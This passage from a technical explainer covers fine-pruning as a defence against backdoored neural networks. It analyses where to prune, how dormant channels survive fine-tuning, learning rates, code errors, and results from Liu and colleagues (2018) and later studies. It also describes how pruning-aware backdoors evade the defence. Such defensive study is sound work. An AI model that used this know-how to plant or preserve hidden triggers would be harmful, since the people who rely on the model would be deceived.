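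This is a plausible starting point, but the backdoor may use non-dormant channels in that layer, as it did in the ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues studied.

In a residual network such as ResNet-18, it isn't obvious what "the last convolutional layer" means. The network consists of blocks, and each block has a shortcut that adds the block's input to the output of its last convolution:

block output = block input + convolution output

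Suppose a channel has the value 2.0 in a residual block's input and the convolution adds 0.3. If the defender removes only the convolution's channel, the sum drops from 2.3 to 2.0. Anything earlier blocks added to that channel, including a response to the trigger, still reaches the classifier through the shortcut.

Because a shortcut can carry a signal past a single pruned convolution, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2023) pruned the last two blocks of their ResNet-18 in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*. Pruning convolutions in two blocks removes more of what goes into the sum of the final block's convolution output and its shortcut, but a signal can still travel around both blocks unless the defender prunes the shortcuts too. Xu and colleagues rank and remove channels in the sum itself, because that is what the classifier receives. Their solution is closer to the original idea, since the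 shortcut cannot carry anything past the pruning once a channel of the sum is zero.

### Which number to average

ReLU outputs are never negative, so averaging raw values gives the same result as averaging absolute values. The choice matters when activations can be negative. Two of the five architectures in BackdoorBench, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large, use activation functions that can output small negative numbers. PreAct-ResNet18 applies the ReLU before each convolution instead of after it, so its last convolution can output positive or negative numbers. A channel that outputs −3 for half of the clean inputs and 3 for the other half has a mean absolute value of 3, but its raw mean is zero, so it looks dormant even though it may separate two classes.

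Taking absolute values too early causes a different mistake. If a filter always outputs −3 and a ReLU follows, the next layer receives only zeros. The channel is dormant, but ranking by absolute value before the ReLU would place it among the active ones. It is safest to average the absolute value of what the next layer receives.

The same principle settles whether to measure before or after batch normalization, a step that many networks place between a convolution and its ReLU. It rescales each channel according to

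y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

where x is the convolution's output, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns. Suppose x averages 5, with μ = 5, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = −3. The normalized output then averages −3, and the ReLU outputs zero unless x rises above 8. Measured before normalization, this channel looks very active. Measured after the normalization and the ReLU, it is almost dormant, which is the correct answer. The speech network of 2018 had no batch normalization, so the original method gives no instruction on this point.

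Averaging over positions can also hide a strong local response. In a channel with an 8 × 8 grid, a single response of 6.4 and zeros elsewhere give the same mean as a response of 0.1 everywhere. The strong response may mark a small detail that distinguishes two classes. A cautious defender can also record each channel's highest activation on clean inputs and look more closely at any low-ranked channel with a high peak.

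### How many clean inputs

The clean inputs are used both to rank the channels and to measure accuracy, and a small sample makes both less reliable. The benchmark's 5% amounts to 2,500 images for either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which is 250 per class for CIFAR-10 but only 25 for CIFAR-100. Channels that serve one class are therefore much more likely to be mistaken for unused ones on CIFAR-100.

The total number of clean images matters for the accuracy floor. If the floor is 4 points below the starting accuracy, a network tested on 100 images falls below it at the fifth additional mistake, so a few unusual pictures can decide when pruning stops. With 2,500 images, it takes 101 additional mistakes.

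Overall accuracy can hide damage to individual classes, even when it is measured on a large sample. If the test photographs are spread evenly over the 1,283 people in the 2018 face experiment, the network could misidentify 51 people in every photograph and still lose less than 4 percentage points of overall accuracy. The defender should therefore check accuracy for each class and restore any channel whose removal makes the network fail on a class, even if overall accuracy remains acceptable.

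Xu and colleagues tested the whole method, including fine-tuning, with a fixed pruning share. It lowered clean accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when she had all of it. Fine-tuning also benefits from more data, so these results don't show how much of the difference comes from a better ranking.

The number of inputs also determines how long pruning takes. Pruning needs no gradients, so Liu and colleagues say it takes little computation, but Wu and colleagues count one run through the clean data for every channel removed. With 2,500 images, pruning all 512 channels of a layer one at a time takes 1.28 million forward passes, while the benchmark's 100 rounds of fine-tuning take 250,000 forward and backward passes. The defender can save time by removing several channels at once, but she then has fewer stopping points to choose from. She can also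 store the pruned layer's outputs once and rerun only the layers after it.

### Zeroing a channel or deleting it

Liu and colleagues delete each pruned channel, along with the next layer's weights for that channel. Many implementations instead set the channel to zero, which leaves the network's shape unchanged. Zeroing is easier to undo in step 6 and more practical in a residual network, where the two outputs added together must have the same number of channels.

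The network produces the same outputs either way, as long as the channel is zero and stays zero. When Xu and colleagues reread the 2018 method, they found that their own code had not ensured this. They report three errors.

The code originally set the selected channels to zero only once, before fine-tuning. Gradient steps then gave those channels new weights, so the supposedly pruned network ended up as an ordinary fine-tuned one. The researchers now set the channels back to zero after every step.

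When pruning only the last layer, the original code zeroed channels in the last convolution inside the final block of a ResNet-18. This changed almost nothing because the shortcut carried the block's input around that convolution. The corrected code prunes channels in the sum after the shortcut, where removing 95% of the 512 channels leaves 26 active, as it should.

Setting a filter's weights to zero makes its output zero, but batch normalization then adds β. After this step, the pruned channels had an average output of 0.331. The researchers now set γ and β to zero as well, and all 153 channels they checked output zero. A constant output carries no information about whether the trigger is present, but it shifts the next layer's sums, which can change clean accuracy and therefore the point at which a defender stops pruning.

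Xu and colleagues give the effect on accuracy only for the three corrections together. With the corrections, the average accuracy lost to the defense in their main image experiments fell from 2.81 to 2.51 points. Backdoored models lost 0.04 points more than their clean twins without the corrections and 0.02 points more with them, a negligible change given an uncertainty of about ±0.3 points.

A mistake in the choice of clean data had a much larger effect on whether the backdoor survived. The code used the same random numbers to draw the attacker's and the defender's images, so the defender was repairing the network with exactly the pictures that the attacker had poisoned, now correctly labeled. After the researchers drew the two sets independently, the number of successful repairs in their main image experiments fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. When they fine-pruned only the last convolutional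 layer, as the 2018 paper recommends, it fell from 18 of 32 to 0 of 32 on this network and attack, whatever share of channels they removed.

A simple test would have exposed all three pruning errors. The defender runs some clean inputs through the network after pruning, and again after fine-tuning, and checks that every removed channel is exactly zero in the input to the next layer.

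## Fine-tuning the pruned network

In the ten-channel example, the pruned network is 93.2% accurate, and the backdoor still works if the trigger drives channel 8. Fine-tuning then briefly retrains the network on clean data. The remaining channels adjust to the loss of the others, which recovers accuracy, and the same adjustments may overwrite a backdoor that pruning missed.

### Why fine-tuning alone can miss a dormant backdoor

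If fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor, pruning may seem unnecessary. Liu and colleagues argue that it is needed because training on clean data leaves dormant channels unchanged. This follows from the way gradient descent works. At one position in an image, a channel computes

z = w·x + b and a = ReLU(z)

and the next layer adds v × a to one of its sums. Here x is the input from the previous layer, w stands for the incoming weights, b is the bias and v is an outgoing weight. If g is the rate at which the loss rises with that sum, the gradients are

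- for v: g × a
- for w: g × v × r × x
- for b: g × v × r

where r is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. When z is negative, a and r are both zero, so all three gradients are zero. If z is negative at every position of every clean input, clean data never produce a gradient for this channel.

Suppose z is −0.5 on clean images and 8 on images with the trigger, and v is 0.5. The trigger then adds 4 to the sum. After a thousand gradient steps on clean images, w, b and v are unchanged, so the trigger still adds 4 as long as it produces the same x. In a channel that is active on clean images, with a = 1 and g = 0.2, the gradient with respect to v is 0.2, so v changes at the first step.

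The channels that fine-tuning cannot change are therefore the ones that pruning removes first, which is the main reason for combining the two.

### How a dormant channel can still change

The argument doesn't explain why fine-tuning alone cut the attack success rate to zero in the 2018 face network, and Liu and colleagues don't explain it either. But a backdoor channel's gradients are exactly zero only if the channel never activates on clean data, and things other than gradients can also change its behavior.

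A channel's average activation is rarely exactly zero. If the channel outputs 10 for one image in a thousand, that image produces a gradient. If that image is in a batch of 100 and g = 0.2, the gradient of v is 10 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.02. The channel therefore changes slowly, in whatever direction reduces the loss on that image.

Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

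new weight = old weight − learning rate × (gradient + decay × old weight)

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned with a weight decay of 0.0005. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by 0.5% in 1,000 steps. They also used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next ones and raises the shrinkage to about 5%. If w, b and v all shrink by 5%, the trigger in the example adds about 3.6 instead of 4, a reduction that is unlikely to disable the backdoor.

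Changes in other layers can matter more. Earlier layers receive gradients through the busy channels, so their output x changes too. The trigger may then activate the dormant channel less strongly, or clean images may begin to activate it, so that the channel receives a gradient. Later layers may raise the correct class's score enough to outweigh the trigger's effect.

### Backdoors in channels that the main task uses

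In the pruning-aware attack that Liu and colleagues built, the backdoor uses the same channels as clean images. Pruning alone fails against this attack because removing those channels would ruin accuracy on clean images. But clean images activate these channels, so fine-tuning on clean data changes their weights and can disrupt the backdoor.

Gradient updates don't guarantee that fine-tuning removes the backdoor. The loss on clean data doesn't measure the network's response to the trigger, so the backdoor disappears only as a side effect of changes that improve performance on clean images. If the network already classifies those images confidently and correctly, the changes are small. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score (its logit) is the predicted probability minus 1. This is −0.4 at a probability of 0.6 and −0.001 at 0.999, 400 times smaller in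 magnitude.

Wu and colleagues found signs of this effect with an attack that poisons only images of the target class and keeps their labels correct. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored network classified 99% of the defender's fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, which then barely changed its activations on triggered images. At 10%, the network's initial accuracy was 92%, and its activations changed much more. They suggest this is why fine-tuning often removes backdoors created by heavy poisoning more easily than those created by moderate poisoning.

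Pruning may help in this situation too, because it lowers accuracy, which raises the loss on clean images and so gives fine-tuning larger gradients.

### Learning rate

Liu and colleagues say that fine-tuning uses a smaller learning rate than the original training because the final weights should be close to the starting ones. Later work shows that too small a rate leaves the backdoor in place.

In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers without pruning them. At the low learning rate used in the original training, a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern blended into the whole image had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.8% after 100 epochs (passes through the data). A learning rate of 0.1 removed backdoors within one epoch but lowered clean accuracy. They therefore repeatedly varied the learning rate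 between 0.0003 and 0.1, which cut the blended trigger's ASR to 8.1% and left clean accuracy at about 94%.

*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for the fine-tuning step of a related defense. A learning rate of 0.001 gave the best clean accuracy but failed against some strong attacks, while 0.1 damaged accuracy badly. The paper used 0.01 by default.

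Xu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with fine-pruning on eight backdoored image classifiers and counted a backdoor as removed if the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 5%. The defender had 5% of the clean data and trained for ten epochs.

| Defense | Learning rate | Backdoors removed | Clean accuracy lost in successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.02 | 2 of 8 | 1.17 points |
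| Fine-tuning alone | 0.05 | 8 of 8 | 4.28 points |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of channels | 0.01 | 3 of 8 | 0.57 points |
| Fine-pruning, 20% of channels | 0.01 | 8 of 8 | 1.12 points |
| Fine-pruning, 40% of channels | 0.01 | 8 of 8 | 3.43 points |

Pruning 20% of the channels and then fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 removed every backdoor and reduced accuracy only about a quarter as much as fine-tuning alone at 0.05. This is good evidence for combining pruning with fine-tuning, but the result came from pruning all the larger convolutional layers. The 2018 version, which prunes only the last convolutional layer, removed no backdoors on these networks.

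The trade-off also appears outside image classification. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, studied world models, which are learned simulators that a controller uses to predict the effects of its actions. Moderate fine-tuning on clean data could preserve normal control but leave the backdoor intact, and fine-tuning strong enough to remove the backdoor substantially degraded control. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a language model with 8 billion parameters to unlearn one known backdoor also weakened others, and that this effect grew steadily with the learning rate.

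*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) gives some theoretical support for these results. It proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, and that a large initial learning rate speeds this up. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so training ends up there wherever it starts. The loss of a deep network has many low points, as well as flat directions along which training on clean data has no effect. The weights of a dormant channel are among these flat directions, so the proof doesn't cover backdoors in dormant channels, which are the ones that make pruning necessary.

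A defender who chooses the learning rate by clean accuracy alone will tend to pick one too low to remove the backdoor, because the lowest rate usually reduces clean accuracy the least. If she doesn't have the trigger, it is safer to use the highest rate whose accuracy loss she can accept.

### Number of epochs

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned until convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement on the clean data. A dormant backdoor doesn't affect the loss on that data, so it can remain after convergence.

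Fine-tuning for more epochs helps only modestly. When Xu and colleagues used the BackdoorBench schedule of 100 epochs instead of their own ten, the number of successful repairs in their main image experiments rose from 37 to 42 out of 48.

They also found that the fall in ASR and the loss of accuracy roughly track the sum of the learning rates over all steps. By this measure, 100 steps at 0.01 are equivalent to 10 steps at 0.1. However, one language model had lost 33.7 points on the MMLU exam after 40 steps of the defense and 32.1 after 120, so almost all the damage came early.

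### Amount and origin of the clean data

The earlier figures from Xu and colleagues on the amount of clean data came from ten image classifiers that had never been poisoned. The researchers also tested backdoor removal on poisoned versions of these classifiers. They pruned 30% of the channels in each of the larger convolutional layers, then trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. For comparison, they fine-tuned unpruned networks at a learning rate of 0.02.

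| Share of clean data | Accuracy lost to fine-pruning, never-poisoned models | Backdoors removed by fine-pruning | Backdoors removed by fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 points | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2% | 3.19 points | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 points | 9 of 9 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 points | 9 of 9 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 points | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 points | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |

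Even with 1% of the data, or 500 images, fine-pruning removed nearly all the backdoors, though it noticeably reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning alone needed at least 20% of the data to succeed in most cases. Because the number of epochs was fixed, training on the full dataset took about 100 times as many gradient steps as training on 1%. The improvement with more data may therefore come as much from the extra training as from the greater variety of images.

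*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-pruning on a wider range of attacks, datasets and networks. With 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class, the median attack success rate (ASR) was 29.5%, 6.0% and 12.4%, and the median relative loss of accuracy was 3.2%, 6.2% and 0.4%. Accuracy fell least with 100 images per class, but the ASR was lowest with 10.

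A defender with little data can partly compensate by using a higher learning rate. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned on only 10% of the training data with a swinging learning-rate schedule. With a peak of 0.1, the blended trigger still had an ASR of 98.8% on CIFAR-100. Raising the peak to 0.3 cut the ASR to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

Fine-tuning on a small sample can also cause overfitting, in which the network learns the particular images instead of the task. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) explains that this can happen because a small set may not cover the whole range of the training data. The defender should therefore keep some clean images out of fine-tuning and measure accuracy on those.

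BackdoorBench takes the fine-tuning images from the training data, which the network may already fit almost perfectly. The network will probably make more mistakes on a validation set that the trainer never saw, so those images should produce larger gradients.

### Which layers to train

Training only the final layer is quick, but it leaves the earlier layers' response to the trigger intact. Sha and colleagues showed this with a backdoored encoder, a network that turns images into features for other classifiers to use. The attack success rate was 99.8% when they trained only the new classifier on top, but fell to 12.7% within one epoch when they trained the encoder as well.

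*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compared several fine-tuning methods without pruning. When the poisoning rate was at least 10%, retraining the final layer was enough to bring the ASR below 5%. It failed at low rates, as these averages over four attacks at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1% show.

| What the defender trains | Clean accuracy | ASR |
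|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Final layer only | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| Whole network | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| Whole network, after resetting the final layer to random weights | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| All layers except the final one, which she resets and then freezes | 91.81% | 15.11% |

Min and colleagues explain the failures by looking at the features that reach the final layer. In heavily poisoned networks, the features of triggered images form a separate group, so a new final layer can classify these images differently. In lightly poisoned networks, the features of triggered images mix with those of clean images from the target class. A final layer that classifies those clean images correctly will also assign the triggered images to that class, so the earlier layers have to change to remove the backdoor.

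Freezing a randomly initialized final layer forces the earlier layers to rearrange their features to suit it. This worked best on average but not every time. Against one attack at a 1% poisoning rate, the attack success rate was still 65%.

For fine-pruning, these results favor training the whole network while keeping the pruned channels at zero.

### The same settings on differently trained networks

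Settings that work on one network may fail on another with the same kind of backdoor. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two sets of image classifiers backdoored with the small-patch trigger from *BadNets*, training on 5% of the clean data for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. The mean ASR fell to 1.5% on eleven models from BackdoorBench but only to 36.9% on eight models of their own.

The attacker's training recipe seems to be responsible. The benchmark trained its models for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while Xu and colleagues trained theirs for 40 epochs at 0.1. When they trained three new models with the benchmark's recipe, fine-tuning reduced the mean ASR to 2.0%. Fine-pruning only the last convolutional layer, which had failed in all 88 attempts on their original models, also reduced it to 2.0%. When they changed the learning rate but kept to 40 epochs, fine-tuning removed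 the backdoor from only one model in three.

The learning rate alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and Xu and colleagues don't name a cause. The backdoors in the new 100-epoch models also started out slightly weaker, with an ASR of 90% instead of about 95%. Since the attacker chooses the training recipe, a fine-tuning setting that succeeds on benchmark models may not work on the user's model.

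### Computing cost

Fine-tuning is only worthwhile if it takes much less computing time than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues report that their networks converged in a few minutes on high-end graphics processors (GPUs). They also say that fine-tuning AlexNet, the design they used for speech, took less than an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

This comparison probably overstates the savings. Their speech dataset had only 3,000 clean training recordings, while the six-day figure comes from another source and is presumably for AlexNet's usual training set of more than a million photographs. Still, fine-tuning a small classifier takes little compute. Sha and colleagues needed about 37 minutes of GPU time for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

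### Adding noise first

Liu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning continues training from weights the attacker chose. The backdoor could survive if some nearby set of weights performs well on clean data and still contains the backdoor. They could not rule this out.

They propose adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, but they did not test it. With enough noise, the network must forget the backdoor, because fine-tuning then amounts to training from scratch. Less noise might still help by activating dormant channels. For example, if noise raises a channel's bias from −0.5 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, clean images that gave z = −0.5 now give z = 0.2, so the channel becomes active and its weights receive gradients.

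It is hard to choose how much noise to add. Noise also damages the main task, the defender may have too little clean data to repair it, and she can't see when the backdoor is gone. Min and colleagues tested an extreme version of the idea by randomizing only the final layer. This lowered the average ASR from 90% to 15% and reduced clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

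## Results of 2018 on face, speech and traffic-sign classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested pruning, fine-tuning and fine-pruning on three backdoored networks, all without the added noise. They planted each backdoor by reproducing an attack from an earlier paper.

| | Faces | Speech | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | DeepID | AlexNet | Faster R-CNN |
| Task | Name one of 1,283 people | Recognize a spoken digit from 0 to 9 | Find stop, speed-limit and warning signs |
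| Clean training examples | About 115,000 photographs | 3,000 recordings | 6,889 images |
| Test examples | About 12,800 photographs | 1,684 recordings | 1,724 images |
| Trigger | A pair of sunglasses | A noise pattern | A Post-it note on the sign |
| Attacker's goal | One chosen person's name | The next digit | Either of the two wrong sign types |
| Clean accuracy | 97.8% | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| ASR | 100% | 77.0% | 99.1% |

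The face photographs are frames from YouTube videos, 100 for each person. The researchers pasted the sunglasses onto the faces of 180 randomly chosen people and labeled the edited pictures with the target's name. The backdoored network was as accurate as the one Chen and colleagues had trained without poisoned images.

AlexNet is an image classifier, so it receives each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. The backdoor is meant to make it classify each digit as the next one when noise is added, with "nine" becoming "zero". This was the weakest of the three backdoors, failing on almost a quarter of the recordings with added noise before any defense.

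For the traffic signs, the researchers added a copy of every training image with a Post-it note on the sign and a random wrong label, so 50% of the training images were poisoned. Faster R-CNN first finds regions that might contain a sign and then classifies each region. In the version Gu and colleagues describe, both stages use the output of the last convolutional layer, so pruning that layer could make the network fail to detect signs as well as misclassify them.

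### Attack success on traffic signs

The traffic-sign attack is untargeted, so any wrong answer suits the attacker. But the network also misreads about 15% of signs that have no Post-it note, and the attacker should get no credit for those. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the two accuracies:

ASR = 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs / accuracy on clean signs)

The ASR is 0 when the two accuracies are equal, meaning the note makes no difference, and 1 when the network misreads every sign with a note.

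After fine-pruning, the network had a clean accuracy of 0.873 and an ASR of 0.288. Rearranging the formula gives the accuracy on triggered signs:

0.873 × (1 − 0.288) = 0.622

Out of 1,000 signs, the fine-pruned network would classify about 873 correctly without the trigger note and 622 with it, a drop of 251, or 28.8%.

Even a network without a backdoor would not have an ASR of exactly 0, because the note covers part of the sign. Gu and colleagues measured such a network's accuracy at 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with a yellow square, which gives an ASR of about 9%. A repair that lowered the ASR to 9% would therefore have removed roughly all of the backdoor's effect.

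For faces and speech, a network without a backdoor would almost never give the attacker's chosen answer, so a full repair should bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to 0. But a low ASR doesn't show whether the repaired network gives the right answer. A face network that misidentified everyone wearing the trigger sunglasses as someone other than the attacker's target would also have an ASR of 0.

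### Pruning alone

Liu and colleagues first pruned each network without fine-tuning. They continued past the sharp fall in ASR, at 68% to 82% of the channels, until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%:

| Network | ASR before pruning | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% |

The starting values for faces and signs are about a point lower than those the paper gives elsewhere, a difference too small to matter here.

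Pruning alone was enough to counter the backdoor in the face network. For the traffic-sign network, the attack success rate was 35% and clean accuracy was about 81%, so the network classified around 53% of signs with the trigger correctly, compared with less than 1% before the defense.

Pruning failed against the pruning-aware attack, which puts the backdoor in the same channels that respond to clean inputs, so removing dormant channels leaves it in place. In the face network attacked this way, about 84% of the channels in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered photographs. Only about 15% of the channels were active in the speech network (roughly 38 of 256) and about 3% in the traffic-sign network (roughly 8 of 256).

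A defender who prunes these networks removes the decoy neurons first, which does not affect the backdoor. On the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate (ASR) dropped. On the speech network, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. On the traffic-sign network, the ASR stayed high even as accuracy fell.

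Making the backdoor resistant to pruning changed clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point for faces and speech, compared with the ordinary attack. For traffic signs, clean accuracy was 2.9 points lower, at 82.0%, so a user whose contract required 84% would have rejected the pruning-aware network but accepted the one produced by the ordinary attack.

### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

The researchers then compared fine-tuning alone with fine-pruning. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and ASR second.

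| Network and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Signs, ordinary | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
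| Signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 2% or less in all four tests on faces and speech. Fine-tuning alone did the same for faces, but it left more than half of the original success rate on speech and barely weakened the ordinary backdoor in the traffic-sign network.

Pruning probably accounted for most of the drop in ASR against the ordinary attacks. Pruning alone cut the ASR to 13% on speech and 35% on signs, and the full method cut it to 2% and 29%. Fine-tuning mainly restored accuracy. On speech, for example, pruning lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and fine-tuning brought it back to within 0.2 points of the original. These comparisons assume that the researchers stopped pruning at the same point in both experiments, which they don't state.

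Against the pruning-aware attacks, fine-tuning had to remove the backdoor itself, and it did so in the face and speech classifiers. Riaño and colleagues, who pruned spiking networks without fine-tuning them, expected fine-tuning to restore accuracy but not to remove a backdoor that pruning had missed. The 2018 results show that it can do both, at least in convolutional networks.

The traffic-sign results are easier to judge as the share of triggered signs that the network reads correctly, calculated with the formula above:

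| Defense | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 6.8% | 50.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 62.2% | 55.4% |

In this case fine-pruning greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The repaired networks are still far from the 82.0% that Gu and colleagues measured on a network without a backdoor. Liu and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack is easier because any mistake counts as a success. That explains part of the remaining ASR, but the honest network was judged by the same standard and its ASR was only about 9%.

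Fine-pruning raised clean accuracy on the traffic signs by 2.4 percentage points for the ordinary attack and 5.4 for the pruning-aware one, probably because the attacks had lowered it. Gu and colleagues found that a similar backdoor with random wrong labels reduced clean accuracy from 90.0% to 86.4%. Training on correct labels could recover some of that loss. These gains are therefore not a reason to expect fine-pruning to improve a network that has no backdoor.

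### A loss of 0.2 or 0.4 points

Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0% in some cases "with only a 0.4% drop in accuracy", but in the results section they give the largest drop as 0.2%. They don't explain the difference, which probably comes from the speech results.

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 0.2 points in each network, from 99.0% to 98.8% for the ordinary attack and from 98.8% to 98.6% for the pruning-aware one. After fine-pruning, the pruning-aware attack had a success rate of 0%. The 0.4-point difference between 99.0% and 98.6% is between two different networks, so it does not measure the effect of fine-pruning alone.

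Of the 0.4-point drop in accuracy, the defense accounts for 0.2 points. The other 0.2 points are the difference between the two attacks before any repair. Both numbers are tiny, since 0.2 points is three or four of the 1,684 test recordings and 0.4 points is about seven.

### Choosing a defense when the attacker can choose too

The defender doesn't know which attack she faces, and the attacker may guess which defense she will use. Liu and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game and define the defender's utility as clean accuracy minus attack success rate. Utility is 1 when the network classifies every clean input correctly and the attack never succeeds, and 0 when the two rates are equal.

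For speech, fine-tuning against the ordinary attack gives a clean accuracy of 0.990 minus an attack success rate of 0.435, or 0.555. The paper reports this difference for the four speech cases that use fine-tuning or fine-pruning, and the other values are calculated from the results above.

| Network | Defense | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | None | 0.220 | 0.208 |
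| Speech | Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Speech | Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| Faces | None | −0.022 | −0.024 |
| Faces | Fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Faces | Fine-pruning | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Signs | None | −0.142 | −0.079 |
| Signs | Fine-tuning | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Signs | Fine-pruning | 0.585 | 0.508 |

On speech and traffic signs, fine-pruning works better than fine-tuning against both attacks, so the defender should choose it whichever attack is used. The defender's worst-case utility with fine-pruning is 0.968 on speech and 0.508 on traffic signs, compared with 0.468 and −0.064 with fine-tuning.

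On faces, fine-tuning ties with fine-pruning against the ordinary attack and leads by 0.001 in accuracy against the pruning-aware one. That difference is about 13 of the 12,800 test photographs, too few to prefer either defense on accuracy. But fine-tuning is simpler, and pruning first showed no clear benefit in this experiment, so the paper's conclusion that the defender should always use fine-pruning doesn't follow from the face results.

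Liu and colleagues also argue that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. This is true for traffic signs, where the defender's utility is −0.064 under the ordinary attack and 0.453 under the pruning-aware attack. On speech, the pruning-aware attack is better for the attacker because it leaves the defender with 0.468 instead of 0.555. Fine-pruning beats fine-tuning on speech against either attack, so the case for fine-pruning doesn't depend on this argument.

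The utility weights a point of clean accuracy the same as a point of ASR. This will not suit every user, since a false identification at a secure door, for example, may be far worse than an ordinary error. But almost any weighting would give the same ranking on speech, because against the ordinary attack, fine-pruning leaves clean accuracy 0.2 points lower than fine-tuning does and ASR 41.5 points lower. On traffic signs, fine-pruning gives both higher clean accuracy and a lower ASR.

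### The face network and the zero-gradient argument

The zero-gradient argument implies that fine-tuning alone should leave a backdoor in dormant channels intact. Results on the three ordinary attacks were mixed. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only 7 points on traffic signs, as expected, but by nearly half on speech. On faces, it cut the ASR from 100% to 0% without changing clean accuracy.

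The face result is hard to dismiss, because both the activation maps and the pruning results indicate that this backdoor depended on dormant channels.

One possible explanation is that the channels were not completely inactive. If Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on the whole face training set, a channel that fires on one photograph in a thousand would receive a gradient from about 115 photographs per epoch. In the speech data, the same rate would give three recordings per epoch. They don't report the learning rate or how much clean data they used for fine-tuning, so this is a guess. This explanation also doesn't account for why fine-tuning worked worse on traffic signs than on speech, which had fewer training examples.

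Changes in the later layers could also have disabled the backdoor. The dormant channels may still have detected the sunglasses after fine-tuning, while the later layers no longer responded to that signal by outputting the target's name. The zero-gradient argument would then be correct about the channels, but its conclusion that the backdoor must survive would be wrong.

The paper doesn't report a comparison of the dormant channels before and after fine-tuning, which could have distinguished these explanations. If the channels' weights had changed, the channels were receiving gradients or shrinking through weight decay. If the weights had stayed the same and the channels still responded to the sunglasses, the change must have happened in later layers.

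Differences in poisoning rates don't explain the pattern either. Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods remove backdoors more easily when more of the training data is poisoned. In the 2018 tests, the traffic signs had the highest poisoning rate, 50%, and their backdoor resisted fine-tuning the most. The rate for faces was at most about 14%, which assumes that the researchers edited every training photograph of the 180 people. The three networks differ in many other ways, so these results aren't evidence against Min and colleagues' finding, but that finding cannot explain the face result.

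### Later measurements of gradients

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) examined the gradients that a backdoored network receives during fine-tuning. The network was a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a trigger image blended into 10% of the pictures. Fine-tuning on 5% of the clean data for 100 epochs lowered the attack success rate only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

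To find out why, Zhu and colleagues sorted the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed their activations. They then measured the size of each neuron's gradient on the first batch of 256 clean images. If dormancy protected the backdoor, the neurons that respond most to the trigger should have had much smaller gradients than the others, but they found no significant difference. All the gradients were very small, which they attribute to the network already fitting the clean images well.

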